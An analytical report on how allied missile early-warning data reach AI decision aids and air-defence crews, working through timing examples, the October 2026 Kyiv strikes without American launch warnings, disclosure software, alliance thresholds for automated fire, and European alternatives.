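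The United States has defence agreements with individual Gulf states but no regional treaty like NATO's, so each partner can set its own limits on sharing data. CENTCOM did not announce which members of the new cell would receive which data. McFeely and colleagues describe a case in which countries A and C will each share data with country B but not with each other. Country B can then have the most complete picture but be unable to show all of it to either neighbour. The United States is likely to be in country B's position in the Gulf.

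A missile-warning feed also leaves out information that crews need for other decisions. Seven weeks after the cell opened, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es. Even a perfect warning of every Iranian launch would not have shown the Kuwaitis where the American aircraft were.

### What an AI aid assumes about allied data

A decision aid can rely on an ally's data only if the ally's sensors have collected them and the ally is willing and legally able to release them. The data must be accurate and arrive within seconds in a form the receiver's software can read. The two countries' rules must also allow the receiver to act on them. UA.News' *How do missile early-warning systems work, and can Europe replace the U.S* (2026) similarly treats detecting a launch, calculating the impact point and passing on the warning as separate tasks.

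Data collection can fail without the ally noticing. American operators rate satellite coverage of a region as fully working only if two satellites can see all of it, and they report any fault that they expect to last more than two minutes. An ally's software needs these reports too, because without them it may treat the absence of a warning during a satellite outage as evidence that nobody has fired.

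What a country may release can depend on which ally receives it, so software that merges data from several countries has to record where each track came from and remove what a particular ally may not see. McFeely and colleagues also describe a trade-off in choosing the secrecy level for the merged data. Some contributors can't see the result if everything is merged at the highest level, but merging at a lower level makes the shared picture poorer, and countries may keep better private pictures that disagree with it. NATO has five levels, from unclassified to top secret, according to a NATO official in The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight*.

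The speed at which data arrive depends on the design of the network. McFeely and colleagues think a central store, from which each user fetches data, is too slow for missile defence. They want sensors to send detections directly to the software that merges them. The data may still have to pass through a security gateway between two classified networks and a translator between two formats, and each adds delay.

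Warning messages can be misleading even when the sensors are accurate. The American instruction covers cases in which an operator releases one missile under two track numbers, reports the wrong type or reports a launch that never happened. The operator then sends a cancellation. If the ally's software cannot read it, the aid may keep recommending interceptors for a missile that does not exist. Lin-Greenberg adds that an enemy could corrupt the data of whichever ally protects its networks least, and the error could then spread to everyone who uses the data.

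### A ten-minute flight, with and without a cue

Suppose a ballistic missile takes 600 seconds to reach a country that has its own radar and an American satellite feed. All the timings here are invented. Without the feed, the country's radar picks up the missile after 420 seconds. Assessment takes 30 seconds, relay to the battery 10, and the interceptor's flight 60. The decision-window formula gives

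600 − 420 − 30 − 10 − 60 = 80 seconds

With the feed, a satellite detects the launch after 40 seconds, and the relay takes 30 because the message has to pass through two countries' networks. The window becomes

600 − 40 − 30 − 30 − 60 = 440 seconds

The allied cue adds six minutes. An AI aid that halved the assessment time would add 15 seconds, with or without the cue. The crew would still need a radar track before aiming, so they would spend most of the extra time on preparation.

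| What happens to the cue | Change to the timings | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | None | 440 s |
| The satellite misses the launch, or the ally withholds the warning | The crew waits for its own radar | 80 s |
| An officer has to approve the release | 2 minutes added | 320 s |
| The message takes 5 minutes, not 30 seconds | 4½ minutes added | 170 s |
| The software can't read the message, so an operator types it in | 1½ minutes added | 350 s |
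| The cue is wrong and the radar searches the wrong part of the sky | Own radar detects the missile a minute later than it would unaided | 20 s |
| The allies have to agree before the crew may fire | 3 minutes added | 260 s |

An inaccurate cue does the most harm in this example, because the crew would have had four times as long to decide without it. A good aid would limit that harm by keeping part of the radar's effort on the rest of the sky. A late cue does less harm, and it still helps if it is less than six minutes late, since the crew would otherwise be waiting for the radar.

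Several moderate delays can add up to a large one. If an officer has to approve the release, an operator has to retype the message and the allies have to consult, the crew has 50 seconds left, compared with 80 for a crew that could act alone on its own radar.

If each of the six assumptions held 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold about 74 per cent of the time. Real failures are unlikely to be independent. A broken network or a political dispute could stop every warning for days. Developers who had tested the aid only with the feed running would not know how it performed without the feed.

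### Whether AI can speed up disclosure

Some of these delays come from foreign disclosure, the process of deciding which classified information may go to another state. Officials have to compare the information with rules that differ by country and subject. CSET's *Coalition Operations* (Probasco, Mayo and Kahn, September 2026) reports that coalitions have tracked national restrictions in "enormous spreadsheets", and argues that AI-enabled software can manage complex disclosure guidance and share information faster. Such a tool might, for example, mark the sentences in an intelligence report that a particular ally may not read.

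The US military and NATO already have software of this kind. Palantir lists "machine-assisted disclosure" among the six basic capabilities of its Maven Smart System, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. NATO (2026) says its version of Maven reached full technical operational capability on 22 June.

This help is probably less useful for missile warnings than for intelligence reports. A warning contains the same few items each time, so officials can decide in advance which ones each ally receives, and an ordinary filter can remove the rest almost instantly. That would eliminate the two-minute approval in the example without machine learning. AI could save more time in the hours before an attack, when allies need reports in ordinary language about an enemy's preparations. At Al Udeid in 2025, signs of such preparations let commanders empty the base and turn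 the launchers before Iran fired.

CSET's main finding is that the chief obstacles to using AI in coalitions are political or bureaucratic. The bureaucratic ones can be reduced. Security approval can take 18 months on American networks, but it took one year for NATO's Maven, with the first stage done in six months. These times cover software approval and don't measure how quickly a warning reaches a battery.

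The political obstacles are harder to remove. CSET reports that the public in allied countries opposes contracts with American technology companies, and that the US government's actions against Anthropic have increased doubts about relying on them. Governments are also seeking their own AI because they are uncertain about American support for allies. Separate national systems could make messages harder to exchange, although McFeely and colleagues point out that a mixture of hardware and software is less likely to fail all at once. Disclosure tools cannot help if a government has decided to withhold the warning.

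### Deciding together at machine speed

Lin-Greenberg argued in 2020 that AI could make alliance decisions harder even when the data arrive. Allies have different interests and accept different risks, so they often need long negotiations. If software detects an enemy moving mobile missile launchers out of their bases, the allies may have only until the launchers disappear to decide whether to act. Lin-Greenberg also expects some governments to trust the software less than others. In a 2018 survey, 25 per cent of Americans said they trusted AI, compared with 17 per cent of South Koreans and 13 per cent of Japanese. The survey is old and covered the public, so it is weak evidence about how officers would behave.

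This argument is compatible with CSET's, because sharing information and agreeing on a response are different problems. Lin-Greenberg's concern applies most strongly before a launch, when software may create a deadline by revealing an opportunity that allies would otherwise have missed. After a launch, the missile's flight time sets the deadline, and an earlier warning gives the allies more time to consult. They would still do better to agree on a response in advance, since even the 440 seconds in the example would be short for a negotiation between governments.

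In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (August 2026) asked which country's threshold should apply when two NATO allies run one automated system but disagree about when it may fire. One ally might require a person to approve each engagement, while the other allows automatic fire within set limits. NATO's principles for responsible AI use, such as accountability, don't settle which ally's rule prevails. If something went wrong, responsibility could fall on the country that fired, the country whose sensors supplied the target, or the commander who set up the network.

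Oktenli's main example of disagreement is weaker than it looks. It contrasts American policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", with a 2021 German coalition agreement that rejected lethal autonomous weapons operating entirely outside human control. The government that made that agreement has since left office. Both positions could also allow a Patriot battery to fire automatically while an operator supervises. In missile defence, allies are more likely to run into trouble over how closely a person must supervise than over whether a person must supervise at all.

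Oktenli proposes that each ally declare its threshold in machine-readable form. A shared system would apply the strictest threshold and record which rule it used, and the allies would practise handling disagreements in exercises. Applying the strictest rule would protect a cautious country from taking part in a strike that its own law forbids, but in missile defence it could let missiles through. If one ally required a person to approve every shot, the whole system would have to work that way, and its operators would fall behind in a large raid.

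The allies could avoid this by declaring separate thresholds for different targets. They might allow supervised automatic fire at ballistic missiles falling towards a defended site and require approval for anything that could be an aircraft. This would still require the software to classify the track correctly, perhaps from another country's data.

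## What happens when allied warning data is missing, late or wrong

In October 2026 Russian ballistic missiles hit Kyiv on several nights without the American launch warning that Ukraine normally receives. Officials in Kyiv and Washington still disagree about why. The case shows how hard it can be for a state that receives shared early warning to tell which part of the system has failed.

### Kyiv, 12 October 2026

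At 10:09 p.m. on Monday 12 October, Ukraine's Air Force reported a high-speed target heading for Kyiv. The air raid alert followed at 10:10, according to UA.News' *Russia attacked Kyiv with five ballistic missiles*. Kyiv Independent journalists in the city centre had already heard explosions, according to their report that night, *Kyiv under missile attack before air raid alert issued*. The Air Force said its radars had detected the missiles only during the attack and it had received no information about launches from Russian territory. It first counted six missiles and later five.

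The strike almost certainly happened on Monday evening, the time given by both the Air Force and reporters at the scene. Military Times says Sunday night, but it also quotes President Zelensky as saying on Tuesday that the strike had happened "yesterday". CBS News' *U.S. may have withheld warnings to Ukraine of Russian strikes* says early Tuesday, possibly because the Air Force lists an evening's attacks under the next day's date.

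The missiles probably came from the S-400, a Russian air-defence system that can also hit ground targets. UA.News' *Explosions from ballistic missiles were heard in Kyiv* reports an early claim that they were RM-48Us, converted from old anti-aircraft and target missiles, and that Russia fired them from its Bryansk region. The Air Force's tally counts S-400 missiles together with the Iskander-M, a purpose-built ballistic missile.

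Two more strikes without warning followed within the week, the last at about 11 p.m. on Sunday 18 October. Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said in NV's *Allies gave no warning on 11 PM Kyiv ballistic strike* (2026) that allied data did not arrive before that salvo but did arrive before another at 3 a.m. The data may also have stopped and then resumed on the night of 13 October, because CBS News' sources thought the American system was working again by 3 a.m. on Wednesday.

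### Why the warning did not come

A senior Ukrainian official said the Americans had told Kyiv they "just didn't see" the launch on 12 October, which he called a weak excuse (Kyiv Independent, *As Russian missiles slip through Kyiv's air defenses without warning*, 2026). Other officials heard that bad weather was to blame. Missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann told the newspaper that the satellites are normally very reliable, but that unusually high, dense cloud could impair them.

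The weather explanation is plausible for an anti-aircraft missile, whose small motor burns only briefly. If the missile accelerated steadily to 2 kilometres per second in 12 seconds on an 18-degree climb, the motor would burn out below 4 kilometres. Thick clouds can reach 10 kilometres, so a satellite might never get a clear view of the flame. An Iskander's motor burns for longer and the missile climbs higher, so cloud would be less likely to hide it. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, said partners had missed S-400 launches before.

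The aviation expert Valerii Romanenko offered a related explanation for the late siren. S-400 missiles fly no higher than 15 to 20 kilometres, so radars detect them only near the target, he said in UNIAN's *Чому Україна не отримала від США попередження про запуск ракет РФ*. The curve of the Earth can't fully explain this, because by the horizon formula a radar 10 metres above the ground could detect a missile 250 kilometres away once it had climbed to about 3.3 kilometres, which would take only a few seconds. More likely causes are the missile's small size, hills, or a radar that was switched off or pointing elsewhere. Romanenko's point applies only to radar, and he noted that American satellites can detect the heat at launch.

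On 19 October Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a different explanation. He said Ukraine's early warning system had had a software problem a few nights earlier, which US European Command was studying, according to Babel's *The US Secretary of State says there may have been problems*. He didn't know what had happened the night before. A software fault in relaying a warning is a different failure from a satellite missing the launch, though both could have occurred on different nights. According to Fakti.bg's *Marco Rubio*, Washington had not said whether the fault was fixed or had caused any of the missed warnings.

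Many Ukrainian officials suspect that the Americans held the warnings back. Shortly before the first strike, Washington had threatened to suspend intelligence sharing unless Ukraine stopped attacking Russian refineries. Several sources told CBS News that the United States may have withheld the warnings intentionally, and Ukrainian officials accused it of "playing" with the system. The Kyiv Independent's Ukrainian and American sources said there had been no decision to cut off intelligence, and the newspaper found no evidence that anyone had deliberately withheld this warning. President Trump and a senior Pentagon official also denied any change. CBS News' sources also said that intelligence sharing in general had continued, so the two reports conflict less than their headlines suggest.

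The missed warnings coincided with a restriction on another American service. On 14 October SpaceX restricted Starshield, the military version of its satellite internet, and Ukrainian drones and vehicles lost their connection above about 160 kilometres per hour. In *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different* (Lastovyria, 2026), the aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse argued that so many reliable systems were unlikely to fail together by chance, and put the chance of a failure in such systems at one in a million or less. But Ihnat said that warnings had failed to arrive several times before, so the failure rate for this system must be much higher. The Starshield restriction was also deliberate, so it can't count as a second improbable accident. It makes a political motive more believable only if the same people influenced both services.

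Officials quoted by Drozdiak, McBride and Krasnolutska in *Ukraine suspects US restricting intelligence sharing on Russian Attacks* see evidence of intent because a warning came before the second wave but not the first. Innocent explanations fit that sequence about as well. Clouds could have moved in the four hours between waves, and technicians may have restarted a faulty program after the first complaint. CBS News' sources also described a lapse earlier in 2026 that the Americans had attributed to needs in the Middle East, which would make it a deliberate choice about resources but not a means of pressure.

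The time stamps would settle much of this. UA.News' *How do missile early-warning systems work* (2026) lists what investigators would need to know: when the sensors detected the launch, when the system generated a warning and whether it reached the Ukrainian military in time. The log would show no detection if the satellite missed the launch, and an undelivered message if someone blocked the warning. Neither government has published such a log. Anadolu's *US senators seek Pentagon watchdog probe into reported Starshield disruptions in Ukraine* reports that nine American senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general on 15 October to investigate the Starshield disruptions, not the missile warnings.

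Zelensky said on 20 October that warnings were arriving again, and thanked the United States after a call with Rubio. KSL's *Zelenskyy says early warning system for Russian missile attacks resumed* reports that Rubio maintained "nothing has changed". A week later, Lastovyria still could not tell how far the lapses were deliberate. Ukraine's Air Force described the gaps in detail and Rubio conceded at least one technical fault, so it is well established that warnings were missing, but the cause is still unclear.

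### The open cut-off of March 2025

The United States had stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine once before, and that time it publicly acknowledged the pause. It began on 5 March 2025, a few days after Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office, and ended on 11 March after talks in Saudi Arabia. Ukraine lost access to data it used to aim long-range weapons and to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government service. Press accounts at the time differed on whether launch warnings stopped too.

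No published measurement shows how those six days affected warning times or interceptions, and a reliable one would be hard to make. If Ukraine normally shot down 40 per cent of ballistic missiles and the loss of warnings cut this to 20 per cent, analysts would need data on about 80 missiles from the period with warnings and 80 from the period without to be reasonably sure of detecting the drop.

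The October 2026 figures also do not show clearly what difference the missing warnings made. CBS News' headline links the missing warnings to six deaths, but the six died in an overnight attack that included the Wednesday salvo, for which the warning system seemed to be working. On the night of 18 October, Russia fired 16 ballistic missiles. According to NV, the Air Force's list of what it shot down includes cruise missiles and drones but no ballistic missiles, even though one wave came with a warning. Zelensky said that Ukraine had almost run out of Patriot interceptors, so a warning may have made little difference to how many missiles got through.

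A warning can still make a difference to people on the ground. Ruslan Alexeyenko, who heads a fire and rescue unit in the Kyiv region, told Lastovyria that his crews move to a safe distance when they receive one. Without a warning, they keep working at a site that Russia may hit again. He had seen such repeat strikes four or five times during the war.

Ukrainian commanders can respond to an announced pause by keeping radars running and telling the public not to rely on sirens, but during an intermittent failure that the supplier denies or can't explain, they may not learn that data are missing until the missiles land.

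### The claim of six to ten minutes

The Ukrainian aviation expert Anatolii Khrapchynskyi says that American satellite data shorten Ukraine's reaction time by six to ten minutes, according to the Czech news channel ČT24. Without the data, he argues, air-defence units would have to stay on alert around the clock and would learn of a missile only when it came within radar range.

Missiles that Russia fires at Kyiv from nearby regions do not fly for that long. The nearest corner of the Bryansk region is about 200 kilometres from the city. The times below come from the free-fall formula, plus half a minute for the engine burn of the larger missiles.

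| Missile | Distance | Whole flight |
|---|---|---|
| Converted anti-aircraft missile, on a low path | 250 km | about 2 to 4 min |
| Iskander-M | 400 km | about 5¼ min |
| Iskander-M near its maximum range | 500 km | just under 6 min |
| Any ballistic missile that flies for 6 minutes | about 530 km | 6 min |
| Any ballistic missile that flies for 10 minutes | about 1,600 km | 10 min |

The two-minute figure assumes that the missile peaks at 20 kilometres and meets no air resistance. The missile would have to average nearly 2 kilometres per second to arrive that quickly, so three or four minutes is more realistic.

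A satellite warning can save only the time between its arrival and the radar's detection of the missile. Suppose a missile covers 250 kilometres in 250 seconds, and a radar detects it 100 kilometres from its target, 150 seconds after launch. A satellite warning that arrives 60 seconds after launch gives the crew 90 more seconds.

Ihnat's account suggests that even this gain may disappear. He said the margin on the night of 18 October was "roughly one minute" for both waves, with and without the allied warning. He also said the Air Force's central command post has to process and verify the partners' data before the sirens sound. If the 250-second flight time is about right, relaying and checking the data took more than three minutes of the warned wave's flight. This is a rough figure from one spokesman, but it suggests that those steps are where to look for lost time. Saving fifteen seconds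 there would lengthen a one-minute margin by a quarter.

Khrapchynskyi may have had a broader set of threats in mind. ČT24 adds that the American satellites can also detect moving launchers, bomber flights and the manoeuvres of MiG-31 fighters before they release their missiles. Signs like these can appear well before a launch, and six to ten minutes would be reasonable for them or for missiles from deep inside Russia. That figure is several minutes too high for the strike of 12 October.

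### When the missing data concern friends

Allies can also lack data about each other's aircraft. CENTCOM confirmed that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, but its announcement doesn't establish a cause, so the case doesn't prove that late or missing allied data was responsible.

Late data alone could cause software to misidentify a friendly aircraft. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second moves five kilometres in 20 seconds. If the software matches a radar track to a friendly position report only when the two are less than five kilometres apart, it will not match a report that is more than 20 seconds old, and it will label the aircraft "unknown". Widening the limit to ten kilometres would allow for a delay of 40 seconds, but the software might then label an enemy aircraft close behind a friendly one as friendly.

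Identification equipment can fail between allies in a similar way. Modern military transponders reply only to queries that carry the right secret codes, so a battery whose codes are out of date gets no reply from a friendly aircraft. Software can show that the battery's codes have expired, but it can't recover the missing reply.

In Kyiv, missing data hid an attack, but missing data about friendly aircraft can suggest an attack when there is none. A crew without launch warnings should therefore be quicker to sound the alarm, while a crew without reliable data on friendly aircraft should be slower to fire. An aid that became "more cautious" whenever a feed failed could do the wrong thing in one of these cases.

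### What software can do when the feed stops

Software cannot detect a missile's flame without sensor data, but it can make better use of the sensors that remain, and Ukraine has several. Ihnat said that the Air Force used its own information to post a warning on Telegram before the first wave on 18 October, and that Ukraine can monitor launches with its own radars and electronic warfare units, which listen for Russian signals.

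Combining radar with intercepted signals can save seconds. If a radar sweeps the sky every ten seconds and software needs three detections to confirm a track, confirmation comes 20 seconds after the first detection. If listening posts have just picked up unusual signals from a known launch area, software could raise the alarm at the first detection. This would cause more false alarms, because a single detection is more likely to be noise than a confirmed track is.

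Microphones help much less against ballistic missiles than against drones. Ukraine tracks drones with a network of microphones, which works because drones fly slowly enough for their sound to arrive first. The sound of a missile 20 kilometres up takes about a minute to reach the ground, and at one kilometre per second the missile flies another 60 kilometres in that time. Acoustic sensors would still be useful during an outage if tracking drones with them let commanders point more radars at the ballistic missiles' likely path.

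Open sources, such as the monitoring channels that people in Kyiv already follow on their phones, have a similar limit. Software could read thousands of posts at once, but most posts about a ballistic missile describe its explosion. They come too late for the first salvo, though they may help to clear the streets before the next. An enemy can also write false posts. A sensible aid would use open sources to raise readiness, not to identify a target.

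Trained models could look for patterns in earlier attacks. The two first waves whose times were reported came at about 10 and 11 p.m., and two later waves came at about 3 a.m. A commander could use this to decide when to have crews rested and radars on, but four salvos are little evidence for a forecast, and Russia can change its timing.

Flagging missing data is simpler and, by some accounts of what happened in October, would have been useful. The sender transmits a short status message every few seconds, even when there is nothing to report. If the messages stop, the receiving screen shows "no satellite data since 21:40" instead of an empty map. NORAD's reports of zero missiles in 1980 worked on the same principle.

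Such a signal reveals a broken link but not a missed launch. If the Americans really did not detect the missiles on 12 October, the status messages would have continued and the screen would have shown no warning. The same would have happened if someone had removed the warnings but left the connection open. The receiver can discover these failures only by checking the feed against its own radars after each attack and recording whether a satellite warning came first. According to press reports, warnings preceded two of the five salvos described above. An aid that kept this record would have shown by the end of the week that the feed was unreliable.

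Silence from an unreliable feed is weak evidence, as with the faulty IFF system on the Gettysburg. Suppose that, judging by radar alone, a contact is equally likely to be a missile or a false echo. If the satellite feed reports 99 per cent of launches, its silence reduces the chance of a missile to about 1 per cent. If it reports only half of them, the chance is still 33 per cent. Software that assumed the feed reported 99 per cent of launches when it reported only half would dismiss a real missile that Ukraine's own radar had found.

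A model trained on data from months when the satellite feed was reliable could learn to treat a satellite warning as almost necessary for a real missile, because in nearly all of its examples real missiles would come with a warning and false echoes would not. Developers could prevent this by deleting the satellite data from some of the training examples. Testing the model with the feed switched off would not be enough, since a model that copes with a complete outage may still trust an intermittent feed too much.

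After several strikes without warning from the allied feed, a crew that used to relax when its screen was empty will probably leave its radars on. This makes sense for a while, but a radar that transmits all night reveals its position and tires its crew. An aid could rotate the duty among several radars and alert commanders when the feed's record had improved enough for them to relax.

All of this depends on working communications. Ukraine's defence ministry was testing backup channels after the Starshield restrictions. If a battery received satellite warnings and its own country's radar tracks over the same foreign-controlled link, one decision or fault could cut off both.

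### European substitutes

France and Germany want to build a European alternative. In 2025 they announced JEWEL, short for Joint Early Warning for a European Lookout, which would combine launch-detection satellites with ground radars and control centres and pass on warnings in real time. It is linked to Odin's Eye, an EU research project that the German company OHB System coordinates and whose participants include Airbus, ArianeGroup, Leonardo and Hensoldt. France has some experience from two small infrared test satellites, called Spirale, which it flew from 2009.

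Europe does not yet have a working satellite warning service, and Hoffmann doesn't expect a replacement for the American one before the 2030s. According to UA.News, the problem is organisation as well as hardware, because Europe's radars, satellites and control centres do not yet form a single system that could issue warnings around the clock.

The most powerful existing radars are badly placed to warn Kyiv. The British early-warning radar at Fylingdales is about 2,150 kilometres away and could detect only objects higher than about 250 kilometres at that distance. A missile from Bryansk or Kursk stays far below that height. Hensoldt's TRML-4D and the Ground Fire radar that Thales is developing can track missiles much closer to the battery they serve, but they would detect a missile launched from deep inside Russia only after it had climbed into view.

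European ownership of the satellites would change who decides whether to share the data, but Ukraine would still depend on others for it. Depending on Europe might be safer, since France, Germany and the EU have supported Ukraine more steadily than Washington has since 2025. A European feed would be most valuable alongside the American one. If each independently reported 90 per cent of launches, Ukraine would receive at least one warning for 99 per cent of them, and a launch that only one system reported would immediately reveal a problem with the other. But thick cloud could stop both from detecting a launch if their sensors used similar wavelengths.

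Even a perfect European system would leave Kyiv with little time. In the example of a 250-second flight, a satellite warning that arrived after 60 seconds and took 30 seconds to verify would leave 160 seconds before impact. That is 100 seconds more than Ihnat's one minute. Ukraine could gain much of that time sooner by getting American warnings to its sirens faster, provided it receives the warnings.
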